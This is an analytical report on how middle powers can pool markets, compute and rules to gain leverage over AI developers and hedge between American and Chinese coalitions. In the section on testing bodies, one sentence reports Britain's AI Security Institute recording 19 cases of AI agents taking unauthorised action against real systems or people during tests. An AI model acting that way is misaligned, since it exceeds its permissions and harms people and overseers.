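Middle powers might be better able to avoid choosing a side if they work together. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that his country was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). Supporters of this approach want middle powers to share computing power, bargain as one market and agree on common rules.

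Computing power is the weakest part of the plan. In May 2025, all countries other than the United States and China together had two-thirds as much AI computing power as China and less than a seventh as much as the United States, and they were already using their chips for other work. A shared data centre could still be worthwhile for running open-weight models, training them in neglected languages and testing commercial AI products.

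Markets are a better source of strength, because these countries produce well over half of the world's output. Suppose a safety test would cost a developer 9, and each of ten countries is a market worth 2 to it. If one country requires the test, the developer does better to leave. If all ten require it, the developer would lose 20 by leaving, so it complies. It would still comply if five members dropped out, because the remaining markets would be worth 10, but if a sixth dropped out they would be worth only 8 and it would leave. An American government that opposed the test could therefore threaten members one at a time. Each member would also be tempted to drop the requirement and let the others take the risk.

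Schwab and colleagues cite two opposing analyses of whether the EU's AI rules will spread abroad as its privacy rules did. In one, the rules stay in Europe because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documents. In the other, companies that sign the EU's code of practice would follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and building a separate version for each market would be expensive. A coalition that wants influence should therefore concentrate on requirements that developers can only meet by changing or testing the model.

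The analyst Anton Leicht thinks middle powers have much less leverage than such plans assume. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU's law has faltered, no international agreement can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI as essential, and technology rules no longer spread abroad unnoticed as they once did. Countries without a frontier developer will suffer much of AI's disruption and receive few of its gains. Leicht fears that a drive for technological sovereignty could leave them on a "permanent periphery", and thinks they should focus on how people use AI at home.

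The study of twenty jurisdictions supports part of this criticism, since most binding duties already fall on companies that use AI rather than those that build models. But it also weakens the conclusion that nothing else is possible, because the EU imposes duties on developers, and other countries can build the testing bodies and incident reporting that a later agreement would need. Such work is useful even without enforcement powers. In July 2026, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people during its tests.

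The Netherlands and South Korea also control hubs in the chip supply chain, and in principle they could threaten to withhold supplies unless they were given model access or a voice in the rules. They would find that threat hard to carry out, because both depend on the United States for defence and the Dutch chipmaking machines contain American parts.

The larger obstacle is that middle powers are already divided. Japan, India, Australia and the EU are in Pax Silica; Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are in WAICO; and Canada and Mexico have joined neither. A coalition with enough economic weight would have to draw from all three groups. Its members could probably agree on incident reports and testing methods, but they would find it much harder to agree on a common prohibition because they differ on human rights and security.

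### Who can hedge, and for how long

A government deciding whether to join WAICO can weigh the benefits of membership against the American technology it might lose. Suppose membership is worth 5. A poor country whose access to American AI is worth only 4 would benefit from joining even if it were certain to lose that access. A country planning a large data centre may value its access at 50, in which case joining is worthwhile only if the chance of losing that access is below 10 per cent.

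The membership lists mostly fit this pattern. Most African members of WAICO have few advanced American chips to lose. Schwab and colleagues also point out that no African state took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention, so WAICO had less competition there. Singapore has much to lose and has hesitated. Kazakhstan is the exception, perhaps because it expects its minerals to make Washington reluctant to punish it.

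The states that can hedge best have something both powers want, such as India's market or Kazakhstan's minerals, as well as more than one supplier and enough engineers to switch between suppliers. These advantages last only for a time. New mines and refineries elsewhere would make Kazakhstan's minerals less valuable. A country's position is weakest while it waits for chip licences. Its position improves once the chips are running, but it will need newer ones within a few years. Hedging will become easier if Chinese chips improve quickly, but a country that wants frontier AI will have fewer alternatives if the American lead grows.

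Hedging is also easy currently because neither coalition requires much of its members. That could change if Washington asked every Pax Silica member to enforce the technology controls that ten countries endorsed in San Francisco. Kazakhstan would then have to enforce American restrictions on China, its neighbour and WAICO partner, and could no longer satisfy both Washington and Beijing.
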